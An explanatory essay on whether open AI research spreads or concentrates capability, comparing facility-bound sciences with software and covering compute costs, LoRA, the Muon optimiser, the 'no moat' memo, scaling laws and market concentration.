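# Open collaboration in AI research and the concentration of capability

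## Why some research needs a central facility and some does not

Open collaboration in AI research means that researchers in many places publish papers, release code and give away trained models, which anyone may use and extend. Thousands of people with no common employer contribute to this work, but capability is still concentrated in a few companies, which own very large computing clusters and produce the strongest systems.

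Some observers expect AI capability to spread, because ideas and software cost almost nothing to copy. Others expect it to concentrate, because only a few organisations can pay for the computing that the best systems need. A third group thinks capability can spread, but only if universities, firms or governments combine their work, money or machines in one project. Part of the disagreement is about whether AI is more like particle physics, which needs a shared machine, or mathematics, which doesn't.

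### Instruments that do not divide

Research takes people's time, ideas, instruments, materials and some way of sharing results. Ideas and written results can be copied freely, and a thousand people can each contribute an hour, although those hours may not add up to useful research. Instruments and materials are harder to share because each exists in only one place at a time. A field is *facility-bound* when its research depends on an instrument too large or costly to split among many small users. People usually also have to work on site, because the beam, the sample or the clean room is there.

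"Too large to split" needs some care, because most instruments also come in smaller sizes. What matters is whether the small ones add up. Take the Large Hadron Collider, the 27-kilometre ring at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Magnets bend protons round the ring, and the energy a proton can have depends on the strength of the magnets and the radius of the bend:

energy (in GeV, a unit of particle energy) ≈ 0.3 × magnetic field (in tesla) × bending radius (in metres)

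A field of 8.33 tesla and a radius of 2,804 metres give about 7,000 GeV, the machine's design energy for each beam. With the same magnets and half the radius, the energy would be about 3,500 GeV. Building more half-size rings would give physicists more collisions to study, but no number of them could produce a 7,000 GeV proton, and the physicists wanted higher energy.

Even at CERN, only part of the work has to happen in Geneva. Engineers must run the accelerator there, but physicists on several continents analyse the recorded data at their own universities.

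High cost alone is a weaker reason to gather research in one place. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists the collider and the Human Genome Project among the successes of multinational science, and says the partners' main motive was to share costs. But the genome project had no single machine like the collider's ring. Its members pooled money, agreed on rules, divided the sequencing among centres in six countries, and merged the results.

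### Benkler's conditions

Programmers around the world wrote the Linux operating system together over the internet, mostly with no common boss and no price on each piece of work. The economist Ronald Coase had argued in the 1930s that people organise work inside firms when managing it costs less than buying it on the market, but Linux fitted neither arrangement. To explain Linux, the law professor Yochai Benkler (2002) described a third, which he named commons-based peer production, in *Coase's Penguin, or, Linux and The Nature of the Firm*. He also set out what a project must be like for it to work.

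The project has to be *modular*, so that contributors can make its pieces independently. Most of the pieces have to be small (Benkler's word is *granularity*), because fewer people will join if the smallest usable contribution is large. *Integration*, which includes weeding out bad contributions and fitting the good ones together, has to take little effort. Pieces can also be too small, because nobody gains from a piece that takes more effort to merge than it is worth.

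Benkler's clearest example of work that many volunteers can share is Clickworkers, a NASA experiment that asked the public to mark craters on maps of Mars. In six months more than 85,000 people visited the site, and volunteers made 1.9 million entries, many of them repeat markings of the same craters. People who came only once did 37% of the work. Software averaged the markings, and NASA's analysts could hardly tell the consensus from the work of an experienced geologist. The analysts also discarded the contributions of an art student who had been drawing circles for a class assignment. Benkler expected that novels, at the other extreme, would be hard to produce this way.

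A project can have people in charge even when combining contributions takes little effort. Linux has a hierarchy of senior programmers who review contributions, and Benkler treats this as one legitimate way of merging work, alongside peer review, shared norms and averaging.

Peer production also requires cheap, common equipment and results that people can copy freely, and these two conditions may matter most for AI. Benkler argues that for more than 150 years the cost of presses, telegraphs and broadcasting equipment determined how people produced information and culture, until desktop computers became so cheap that human creativity was the main scarce input left. He even claims that a project's total cost does not limit peer production at all. That is plausible for work that consists of human hours, since thirty thousand people can each give a few evenings. It does not hold for a project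 that needs a single large machine, such as a collider, because the machine cannot be divided into parts that people use separately.

### The fields compared

Chip fabrication meets almost none of the conditions for working without a central facility. A modern processor goes through many hundreds of manufacturing steps, and an error at any of them can ruin it. If each of 1,000 steps leaves 99.9% of the chips intact, about 37% survive the whole process. At 99.5% per step, fewer than 1% do. A network of amateur workshops passing wafers between them could not work that precisely. The equipment is also too expensive for them. A single company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest layers, and each costs well over $100 million. The design of a chip, though, is a computer file. Since the early 1980s an American service called MOSIS has put designs from many universities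 on shared wafers, so students can design chips without working at the factory that makes them.

Laboratory biology is an intermediate case. Thousands of laboratories have their own benches, freezers and microscopes, so the field has no single centre. But the work happens on site and needs trained staff and a steady supply of materials. Checking another group's result is slow because a laboratory has to obtain the same cells or animals and repeat weeks or months of experiments. Biology research can therefore be spread across institutions much more easily than across individuals.

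Mathematics needs almost no equipment, and in 2009 the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers tested how widely the work could be shared. His Polymath Project invited anyone to use the comments on his blog to help find a new proof of a known theorem, the density Hales–Jewett theorem. The theorem is roughly that in a noughts-and-crosses grid with enough dimensions, any fixed share of the cells, however small, must contain a complete line. Participants posted short, half-formed ideas, and in about six weeks they had the outline of a proof. The project succeeded, but a few dozen people did the work, nearly all with serious training, and someone still had to grasp the whole argument and write it up.

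The work in a later Polymath project was easier to divide. Yitang Zhang had proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 70 million. Participants could improve different parts of his argument, and everyone could see at once whether the figure had dropped. With the help of a new method from James Maynard, the project lowered it to 246.

Software meets the conditions best. A programmer needs only a laptop, the boundaries between modules are explicit, automated tests reject many faulty contributions within minutes, and copying the finished product costs nothing.

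Most fields include some work that needs a central facility and some that does not. Galaxy Zoo, which astronomers launched in 2007, used images from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, whose telescope stands in New Mexico. Volunteers could not have divided up the telescope's work, but they could sort its pictures of nearly 900,000 galaxies by shape. More than 100,000 people supplied over 40 million classifications, enough for dozens of independent classifications of each galaxy.

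Laboratories work out the structures of proteins separately, with expensive X-ray sources and microscopes, but since 1971 they have deposited the results in one archive, the Protein Data Bank, which anyone can use, including companies. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained its protein-structure system AlphaFold on roughly 170,000 structures from the archive, so one well-funded firm built its system using decades of public work by many laboratories.

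### The early view of AI

Before the era of large models, writers on advanced AI tended to think that building it would not require a central facility. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) compared building AI with scanning a human brain neuron by neuron and then improving the copy. He argued that the scan would probably take mature nanotechnology and that running the copy would take far more computing power than the brain itself has, so somebody would surely build an AI first. He expected AI to become easier to build as computing power grew, because builders would need less theoretical understanding. He also thought that a strictly local effort might be enough if the outcome depended on the first system to cross some threshold. A local effort could still be large; his example of a feasible one was raising a hundred million dollars, which he thought vastly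 easier than changing the politics of the whole world.

Bostrom drew the same contrast more cautiously. He thought brain emulation would require many kinds of expertise and a great deal of equipment, and biological enhancement so many inventions and tests that it would need the backing of an industry or a national programme. AI could come from a very large research programme, a small group, or even a "lone hacker", depending on the system's design. A system with many parts that engineers must tune together and fill with hand-made content would require a large project. But if the system rests on a few correct principles, a small team or one person might manage the last step, especially if earlier work is public. In a passage on how governments might monitor such projects, he wrote that AI research, unlike emulation, needed only a personal computer.

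Bostrom's argument was fair for much of the AI research of 2014, but his test counts the parts of a system and leaves out the size of the machine needed to run it. It therefore misses simple designs that a small team can write down but that become capable only after an enormous amount of computing. Large language models have turned out to be such designs.

### Training, weights and compute

A language model consists of a fixed procedure and a very long list of numbers, its *weights*, that together predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The weights start random. In *training*, a computer runs the model on real text, compares each prediction with the token that follows, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. The result is usually a *base model*, a large general model that others adapt for their own purposes.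 Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model.

*Compute* is the processing power that goes into training, testing or running AI systems, and engineers count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Two rules of thumb give the scale:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

compute to generate one token ≈ 2 × number of weights

Generating a token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Training takes three times as much per token because the computer must also work out how to adjust the weights. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second would need about 500 years to do this, and ten thousand such chips would need 18 days. Generating a token with the trained model takes only 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP,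 and the model fills 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a single server can run a model that took a large cluster to train. Models at the *frontier*, the most capable in existence at a given time, can need much more hardware for both training and use.

Only some AI work meets Benkler's conditions. Writing code, inventing methods, assembling data and testing finished models are much like software development, but a large training run is not. Its organisers can split the text among thousands of chips, but every round of adjustments starts from the weights that the previous round produced, so the chips have to merge their results repeatedly before they can go on. Integration is the difficult step, and it is a strong reason to put the chips in one building with very fast links between them. Volunteer computing projects such as Folding@home avoid this problem because their pieces run almost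 independently. As with the collider, only some things add up. Anyone can total FLOP across machines, but ten models trained separately, each on a tenth of the compute, do not in general amount to the model that the full budget would have produced.

This limit may be less fixed than the collider's ring, for three reasons. Researchers are attempting *decentralised training*, in which one model is trained on machines in many places, with many owners, over ordinary internet connections. *Algorithmic progress*, meaning improvements in method, gives the same capability for less compute. *Distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another, can spare a latecomer part of the original work.

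### Degrees of openness

A finished model can be more or less open. Outsiders can use a *closed model* only through its owner's service, on terms that the owner can change. Anyone may download the weights of an *open-weight model*, whether or not the maker publishes the training data and code. For *open-source AI*, the maker also publishes enough of the code and enough information about the data for others to study, change and rebuild the model. Rebuilding it still takes as much compute as the original training, or less if methods have since improved, so most people can run a fully open large model but few can rebuild it.

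Openness covers more than models. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) treats it as several separate dimensions, each a matter of degree, and considers source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. Bostrom judged the leading companies of the time to be highly but not maximally open, with researchers who regularly published and sometimes released code. He did not list trained weights separately, though they have since become the main subject of debate about openness.

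### Three questions under one word

When people say AI is concentrating or spreading, they may be talking about who takes part in the research, who holds the best system, or who can run a system of a given capability. One of these can become more concentrated while another spreads. In the chip industry, many engineers design chips, a handful of companies can manufacture at the leading edge, and nearly everybody owns a processor.

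The number of people who build a system is a poor indicator of who controls it. Bostrom points out that the Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, most of them construction workers and plant operators, while decisions rested with the military and, above it, a government that answered to roughly a tenth of the world's adults.

Holding the best system and being able to run a *given* one are the pair that people mix up most easily. Write F(t) for the capability of the best closed model at time t, and O(t) for that of the best open-weight model. The *lag*, L, is the time between a closed model reaching a level and an open-weight model matching it:

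O(t) = F(t − L)

Suppose open models always stay one year behind the frontier. Anyone with suitable hardware can then use each level of capability a year after the frontier reaches it, but the few companies in front stay in front. If the frontier rises by g points a year on some scale and the lag is L years, the gap in capability is g × L points. With a one-year lag, the gap is 10 points when the frontier rises by 10 points a year, and 20 points if progress doubles in speed. A hospital that wants a model good enough to read scans should care about the lag, but a government that fears one company pulling away from all the others should care about the gap, which can grow even when the lag stays the same.

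## The case that open AI research spreads capability

Most people who expect AI capability to spread also build or promote open models. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, is probably the best known. He worries that a few proprietary systems will "mediate everyone's digital diet", as quoted in early 2024 by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, has opposed licences for large models because he thinks they would slow open development. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, cares most about people's freedom to use, study, modify and share a system without asking permission. Nathan Lambert, who trained open models at the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), argues that researchers need open models to work on.

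Proponents argue that a computing cluster is only as useful as the methods its owner knows, and that methods are very hard to keep private. They do not need to claim that everyone can build a giant cluster.

### The argument from shared ideas

Any number of laboratories can use a better training method at once, which isn't true of a chip. If somebody publishes a method that halves the compute needed for training, a company with 100,000 chips can do what used to take 200,000, and a university with 100 chips can do what used to take 200. The university can train models that were out of its reach, so a given level of capability has spread. But the company still has a thousand times as much compute. Shared ideas therefore do more to spread any given capability than to change who has the best system.

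When researchers publish a result, everyone else can build on it. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model in January 2025, LeCun pointed out that DeepSeek had drawn on open research and on Meta's software and models, and that everyone else could now draw on DeepSeek's work.

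Advocates also think that many independent attempts beat one plan when nobody knows which idea will work. If each new idea has a 2% chance of succeeding, a laboratory that tries five has about a 10% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98⁵), while a hundred groups that try one each have an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The advantage shrinks if the groups all pursue the same fashionable idea. It disappears if a fair test costs more than a small group can afford, and people disagree about how often that is true in AI.

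The last premise is that secrets get out. Sometimes a rival can reproduce a result just from knowing that it is possible. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, but kept the training method private. Four months later DeepSeek published the weights of a comparable model, R1, and described how it had trained the model.

Staff also take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reports figures from the data company Zeki showing that 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. This is good evidence that knowledge leaves, but 60% of these people went to three other very well-funded companies, so much of what they know may circulate among the leaders without reaching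 the public.

### Adapting a model on one machine

A researcher starting a project today can get most of what she needs for free. She reads preprints, which are papers that authors post online before journal review. She writes her code in PyTorch, a free library developed at Meta, and downloads a base model from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data. CSET noted that this lets academics and small firms work with models they could not afford to train, though many still lack the data or compute for serious experiments.

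Adapting a downloaded model (*fine-tuning* it) used to mean adjusting all of its weights. For each weight, the usual training software also keeps a gradient, which is the direction in which the weight should move, and two running averages, so fine-tuning takes far more memory than running the model. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, avoids most of this. The researcher leaves each original matrix of weights W alone and trains a small correction, which she writes as the product of two thin matrices:

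new weights = W + B × A

B has only r columns and A has only r rows, where r is a small number called the rank. If W has n_in columns and n_out rows, the correction contains r × (n_in + n_out) numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses a rank of 8 for matrices about 4,096 wide. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights, while the correction has 8 × 8,192 = 65,536, or 256 times fewer. The correction can't represent every change to W, but it is enough for many tasks. The original paper, *LoRA* (2021), reported 10,000 times fewer trainable numbers than full fine-tuning on GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights.

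Memory fell only threefold, because the frozen weights still have to fit on the machine. *Quantisation* shrinks them by storing each one with fewer bits. Four bits can represent 16 values, such as the whole numbers from −8 to 7. With a step size of 0.1, the software stores the weights 0.237, −0.512 and 0.689 as 2, −5 and 7, and reads them back as 0.2, −0.5 and 0.7. Each weight is slightly wrong, but the model usually works nearly as well. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 70 billion weights shrinks from 140 gigabytes to about 35, plus a little for the step sizes. In 2023 Tim Dettmers and colleagues combined the two techniques in a method called QLoRA and fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on a single 48-gigabyte processor.

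A LoRA correction is also a small file that people can share separately from the model. *Semantic-guided LoRA Parameters Generation* (2025) describes a growing public collection of ready-made LoRAs on Hugging Face and Civitai, a site for image models.

### From a hobby contest to a trillion-weight model

The best example of the whole argument is probably the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants must train a model with 124 million weights on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, until its validation loss (its average error in predicting text it hasn't seen) falls to 3.28. That is roughly the level of the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Everyone uses a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The record list in *modded-nanogpt*, the contest's code repository, starts with a 45-minute run from May 2024,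 based on code by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher.

By January 2025 contestants had cut the time to 3 minutes. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record then barely moved until July, but fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds by the autumn. A run at that speed uses about 19 minutes of total chip time, which costs roughly a dollar at $3 per chip-hour. Jordan's *modded-nanogpt* lists 0.73 billion training tokens for the three-minute version and 10 billion for the starting point, so nearly all the gain came from learning more per token rather than processing tokens faster.

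Keller Jordan, who ran the contest, introduced its most important invention in October 2024, when it cut the record from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. It was Muon, an *optimiser*, which is the part of the training software that decides how far to move each weight. The standard optimiser, AdamW, treats every weight separately. Muon treats a whole matrix of weights at once. Any proposed change to a matrix is a sum of simpler changes in different directions, and normally a few strong directions swamp the others. Muon gives all of them about the same strength, by putting each strength x through this formula five times:

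x → 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

A strong direction at 0.9 ends up at about 0.68 and a weak one at 0.1 ends up at about 0.71, so the ninefold difference almost disappears. The computer can apply the formula to the whole matrix with ordinary multiplications, which chips do very fast, so it never has to separate the directions. In *Muon optimizer*, Jordan claims more than 30% better use of training data with less than 3% extra running time. He credited six co-authors and published the method as a blog post with free code.

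Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, then tried Muon on much larger models. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) report in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that Muon's advantage faded in longer runs with bigger models because some weights kept growing. They added weight decay, a standard technique that pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each step. They also found that Muon moved the weights too little in large matrices and too much in small ones, so they rescaled each update by 0.2 × √(the longer side of the matrix). They estimated that, with these changes, Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's training compute. They trained a model called Moonlight on 5.7 trillion tokens, which took about 10²³ FLOP by the 6 × weights × tokens rule, and released it with their code.

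The next round of experiments ran into another problem with attention scores, which determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. In a trial model with 53 billion weights, the largest scores quickly passed 1,000, which can wreck a training run. Moonshot fixed this by checking the scores after every update and, wherever one exceeded 100, shrinking the weights that produced it. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the company then trained a model with 1.04 trillion weights on 15.5 trillion tokens without any sudden jumps in the error. Kimi K2 uses only about 32 billion of its weights for any one token, so training took around 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about five million times as much as a three-minute speedrun. Moonshot released the weights in July 2025, nine months after Muon's first record.

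The improvements then became part of publicly available software. PyTorch's *Muon* page now lists both Jordan's version and Moonshot's as options in the standard library, and NVIDIA supports Muon in its own training software.

How much Muon saves is less certain than Moonshot's figure suggests. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford tuned the competing methods more carefully and found that the advantage of such optimisers over AdamW shrank from 1.4-fold at 100 million weights to 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) found that Muon matched or beat AdamW on larger models, in runs of up to about 5 × 10²² FLOP. *Dion3* (2026) attributes part of Moonshot's success to luck, because the company's model design and the software of the time happened to suit Muon. A hobbyist contest produced a method that works at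 scale, but a company with a large cluster had to find and fix the method's flaws.

Jordan went to OpenAI, and Yuchen Jin, one of his co-authors, said in 2025 that the blog post had got Jordan the job. The idea stayed public, but a closed company hired the person most likely to have the next one, which is the opposite of the leakage advocates usually describe.

AI agents may soon compete alongside people in the speedrun. In 2026, Prime Intellect, a company that works on decentralised training, set agents to work on it and published about 10,000 run logs. The agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but they had trouble coming up with new ideas and needed human records to keep improving. If agents overcome these limits, the number of independent attempts will depend less on how many people are interested and more on who can pay for the runs.

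### The "no moat" memo

In early April 2023 a senior Google engineer, whom Fortune (2023) named as Luke Sernau, circulated a memo inside the company arguing that open models would overtake both Google and OpenAI. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the text that May in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* and said they disagreed with it.

Sernau wrote a month after someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA model. Within weeks, outsiders had fine-tuned it on a single gaming graphics card, run a 4-bit version on a MacBook and used it to train a chatbot called Vicuna for $300. He wrote that they were doing things with $100 and 13 billion weights that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion. He gave LoRA much of the credit because it let people stack one cheap improvement on another. He also thought outside researchers were exploring the possibilities far more broadly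 than Google could.

Several of his predictions held. Fine-tuning at home became routine, and researchers kept leaving for rivals and taking what they knew with them. He said no one could keep tight control over models because people could always pick a freely available one, and for many uses they can. He also advised Google to publish the weights of small models, which it began to do in February 2024 with the Gemma family.

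His main prediction failed. He expected small models with accumulated improvements to beat very large ones, and open alternatives to surpass OpenAI unless it changed its stance. The strongest open models are now very large themselves (Kimi K2 has 80 times as many weights as the models that impressed him), and closed models have stayed ahead, though researchers measure the lag in different ways. He also doubted that anyone would pay for a restricted model if a free one were about as good. Many customers have paid, presumably in part because the free models weren't as good.

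The evidence Sernau relied on was also weaker than it looked. Vicuna's developers had used GPT-4 to judge its answers, a method Sernau himself called suspect. Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley tested similar models in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). Human raters thought the imitations were about as good as ChatGPT, but the models had mostly learned its style and had hardly improved on the base model in factual and reasoning tests.

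### Closed laboratories read more than they publish

One objection to the argument from shared ideas is that the sharing goes mostly one way. Closed laboratories can read every preprint and use every free software library, but they don't have to share anything in return. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, design, training data and compute from its March 2023 technical report on the model.

Google DeepMind had been one of the more open companies, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it too had tightened its vetting of papers. The report drew on seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). The company now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. "I cannot imagine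 us putting out the transformer papers for general use now", said one of the scientists, quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to protect its teams' ability to contribute.

Delaying publication matters even if every method is eventually published. Suppose a laboratory finds ten useful methods a year and keeps each one private for six months. At any moment it has about five that outsiders lack. If it keeps each one private for a year, it has about ten. Only leaks and independent rediscovery reduce that number. More open research doesn't, because the laboratory can read it too.

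Advocates therefore rely heavily on the argument that secrets leak. Sernau argued in the memo that secrecy was a "moot point" while rivals kept hiring away senior researchers. LeCun has long argued that good scientists won't join a laboratory that stops them publishing. If he is right, a company that keeps its research secret loses some of the people it depends on.

Researchers may well prefer to publish, but this preference doesn't seem strong enough to force the leading companies to be open. Nolan reports that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki suggests that DeepMind's publication rules may have contributed to this fall, but staff also mentioned cash-heavy offers from rivals, the appeal of shares in companies about to go public, and the shift towards commercial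 work on Gemini, Google's main model. Anthropic, which doesn't publish how it trains its leading models, had a ratio of 22 to 1 in 2025.

Open research can spread capability even if some leading laboratories don't take part. Moonshot published its fixes to the Muon optimizer in enough detail for PyTorch to adopt one of them, and DeepSeek did much the same with its reasoning method. As long as a few capable laboratories keep publishing, public knowledge will keep growing, though it may stay behind what the closed companies know.

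### Somebody has to pay for the base model

Another objection is that community work usually starts from a model that a company paid to train. The outsiders who impressed Sernau in 2023 were nearly all working with Meta's weights. LoRA makes it cheap to change an existing model, but a small correction adds little to the broad ability from the original training.

Advocates answer that a release can't be undone. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep using them even if the company stops releasing models, and one willing supplier is enough to serve everyone. This is right about any particular level of capability, but it doesn't help people keep up with the frontier. An old base model falls further behind each year, so they need someone to keep paying for new ones, and whether suppliers will do so depends on their motives.

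In the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James makes a different complaint about relying on companies' weights. People with only the weights can run and adjust a model, she argues, but can't fully study it because they don't know what went into it. Her example of the alternative is Olmo, a language model that Ai2 released with its training data, code and intermediate versions. Researchers inserted new facts into Olmo's training data and watched the model memorise and forget them, which they couldn't have done with weights alone.

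Olmo also shows that a base model doesn't have to come from a company selling AI, but Ai2 still had to find the money and the chips. Lambert accepts this. His ATOM Project, launched in August 2025, calls for American laboratories with 10,000 or more leading-edge chips to train open models, and he doesn't expect volunteers to supply the chips.

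## The case that the cost of computing concentrates capability

Bostrom remarked in 2014 that AI research needed only a personal computer, whereas Lambert has since called for laboratories with 10,000 or more chips. For people who expect capability to concentrate, this change is the most important fact about the field. They think AI research now depends on access to a computing cluster, and that very few organisations can pay for one large enough to train the best models. They can accept that ideas spread, because if every laboratory knows the same methods, the one with the biggest cluster should still get the best model.

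### More compute, better models

The case starts from *scaling laws*, which are regular relationships between a model's error and the resources that went into training it. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

error ≈ 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the part of the error that no amount of training removes. A model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens has an error of about 1.94. Ten times the compute, split evenly between more weights and more text, lowers it to 1.86, and another factor of ten lowers it to 1.81. Each step costs ten times as much as the last and reduces the error by a little less.

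Small drops in error can still be worth the expense, because they have tended to come with useful new abilities. The drops are also predictable. Korinek and Vipra (2024) point out in *Concentrating Intelligence*, an economic study of the market for large models, that this predictability makes investing less risky. A company can estimate how much better its next model will be before it spends the money.

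Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the compute in frontier models grew about 4.1-fold a year over 15 years, while spending on it grew more slowly, about 3.1-fold a year, because chips were getting cheaper. The computing for Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $130 million in 2023. They say simple extrapolation could lead to trillion-dollar models by the end of the decade. That seems too fast even on their own numbers, since 3.1-fold annual growth from $130 million gives roughly $350 billion in 2030. They also expect growth to slow eventually, because no industry can outgrow the whole economy forever.

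Companies also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, so they spend much more in total than any one training run costs. At the start of 2026, Amazon told investors it expected to make about $200 billion of capital investments that year. Alphabet, Google's parent, gave a range of $175 billion to $185 billion, and Meta gave $115 billion to $135 billion. Some of these companies have since raised their plans. The totals include warehouses and ordinary cloud services, but AI data centres account for most of the recent increase.

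Single sites have grown as well. Elon Musk's company xAI opened its Colossus cluster in Memphis in 2024 with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At roughly $30,000 each, the chips would cost $3 billion, not counting the building and the network. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, expected the first gigawatt data centres to open in 2026. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts with cooling, a gigawatt is enough for 700,000 of them. In principle, a training run that takes 10,000 chips 18 days would take 700,000 chips about six hours.

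### Fixed costs and the number of suppliers

Training a model costs the same whether it then has ten users or a hundred million. Call this fixed cost F, the running cost of one unit of output c, and the number of units sold q:

average cost per unit = F/q + c

Suppose two firms each spend $1 billion to train equally good models, then sell output in units of a million tokens, each of which costs $2 to generate. The larger firm sells a billion units, so its average cost per unit is $3, with $1 for training and $2 for generation. The smaller firm sells 100 million units, so its average cost is $12, with $10 for training and $2 for generation. At a price of $5 per unit, the larger firm makes $2 billion, which it can put into its next model, while the smaller firm loses $700 million. The smaller firm would have to sell about 333 million units to break even at that price.

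The same reasoning gives a rough limit on how many equal firms a market can support. If customers buy Q units in total at price p, then

number of firms ≤ Q × (p − c) / F

In the example, Q is 1.1 billion and the margin is $3, so the market can support three firms. If the next generation of models costs $3 billion to train, it can support only one, unless the market grows too.

Korinek and Vipra argue that rising training costs push the industry towards *natural monopoly*, where one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several could. But better models also attract more customers, and Korinek and Vipra think it is unclear whether costs or expected profits will grow faster. The economist John Sutton argued in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) that when firms can raise quality through fixed spending, and customers flock to the best product, a bigger market leads firms to spend more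 instead of making room for new ones. AI seems to fit this description as long as many customers want the best model rather than a good enough one, so market growth may do little to reduce concentration.

Korinek and Vipra nonetheless saw fierce competition in November 2024. When they wrote their first draft, in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. A little over a year later, 16 laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4 on a popular ranking in which users choose between two anonymous answers. OpenAI's top model would win only about 55% of the time against Google's. Many observers thought prices barely covered running costs, which means that p was close to c in the formula above and hardly any laboratory was earning back F.

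Customers benefit while AI firms compete at a loss, but only for as long as investors tolerate the losses. Korinek and Vipra compare this with the early internet platforms, which competed at a loss for years until a few survivors dominated. Some AI firms had already given up competing alone. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing played an important part in these deals.

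Korinek and Vipra are less worried about some of the other forces that made platforms dominant. A social network is more useful when your friends are on it, but a chatbot benefits little, if at all, from having them as users. User data improve a model, though they are not the main source of its quality. Inertia matters more, since people tend to stay with the assistant they know. AI laboratories also have an advantage that platforms lacked, because they can use better models to write code and speed up work on the next one. Korinek and Vipra warn that this could let a leader pull further and further ahead if progress doesn't get harder too quickly.

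Another danger is that a laboratory that rents its cluster from a rival can lose access to it or have to pay more for it. The companies that own the clusters also own, fund or compete with the laboratories that use them. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, was its exclusive cloud provider and began developing competing models. Google designs its own chips, while almost everyone else bought from Nvidia, which had 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors according to one estimate from early 2024.

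Korinek and Vipra suggest several remedies:

- Regulators could require firms to share some data, and common technical standards could make it easier for customers to switch.
- Competition authorities could review exclusive cloud contracts and deals like Inflection's as closely as ordinary mergers.
- Governments could fund public research, require companies to disclose how their models are built, or encourage open models.
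- Rules like those for electricity companies could stop the owner of a dominant model from refusing customers or favouring its own products.

Most of these measures would make the market fairer without making training cheaper. Disclosure and open models go further because they let newcomers build on work that others have paid for. Korinek and Vipra add that both could conflict with safety if future models are dangerous enough.

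Having few suppliers doesn't prove that they can overcharge. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, repeats the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration can also rise because efficient firms win customers. This matters less to the question of who holds the best system, since a company that charges a fair price still decides who can use its model and on what terms.

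### What happened to university research

If AI research depends on computing clusters, researchers without one should have lost ground when AI began to need them. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, tested this with 171,394 papers from 57 leading computer science conferences between 2000 and 2019. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won ImageNet, an image-recognition contest, after its makers trained it on graphics processors, which most people then used for video games. Few researchers had expected this, so Ahmed and Wahed treated the result as an outside shock that changed 10 AI conferences and left the other 47, in fields such as software engineering, much as they were.

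They then used those 47 conferences to estimate what would have happened at the AI conferences without the shock. This is the *synthetic control* method. It builds an artificial comparison that follows the AI conferences closely before 2012, and counts any gap that opens afterwards as the effect. The gaps, in papers per conference per year, were large:

| Authors' institution | Papers compared with the estimate |
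|---|---|
| 46 technology firms in the Fortune Global 500 | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40 |
| Universities ranked 51–200 | no clear change |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −6 |

The firms mostly worked with universities, especially highly ranked ones. Of the extra papers by firms of all kinds, about 41 per conference per year had university co-authors and 8 did not. Joint papers with the top 50 universities rose about six times as much as those with the 200 universities ranked 301 to 500.

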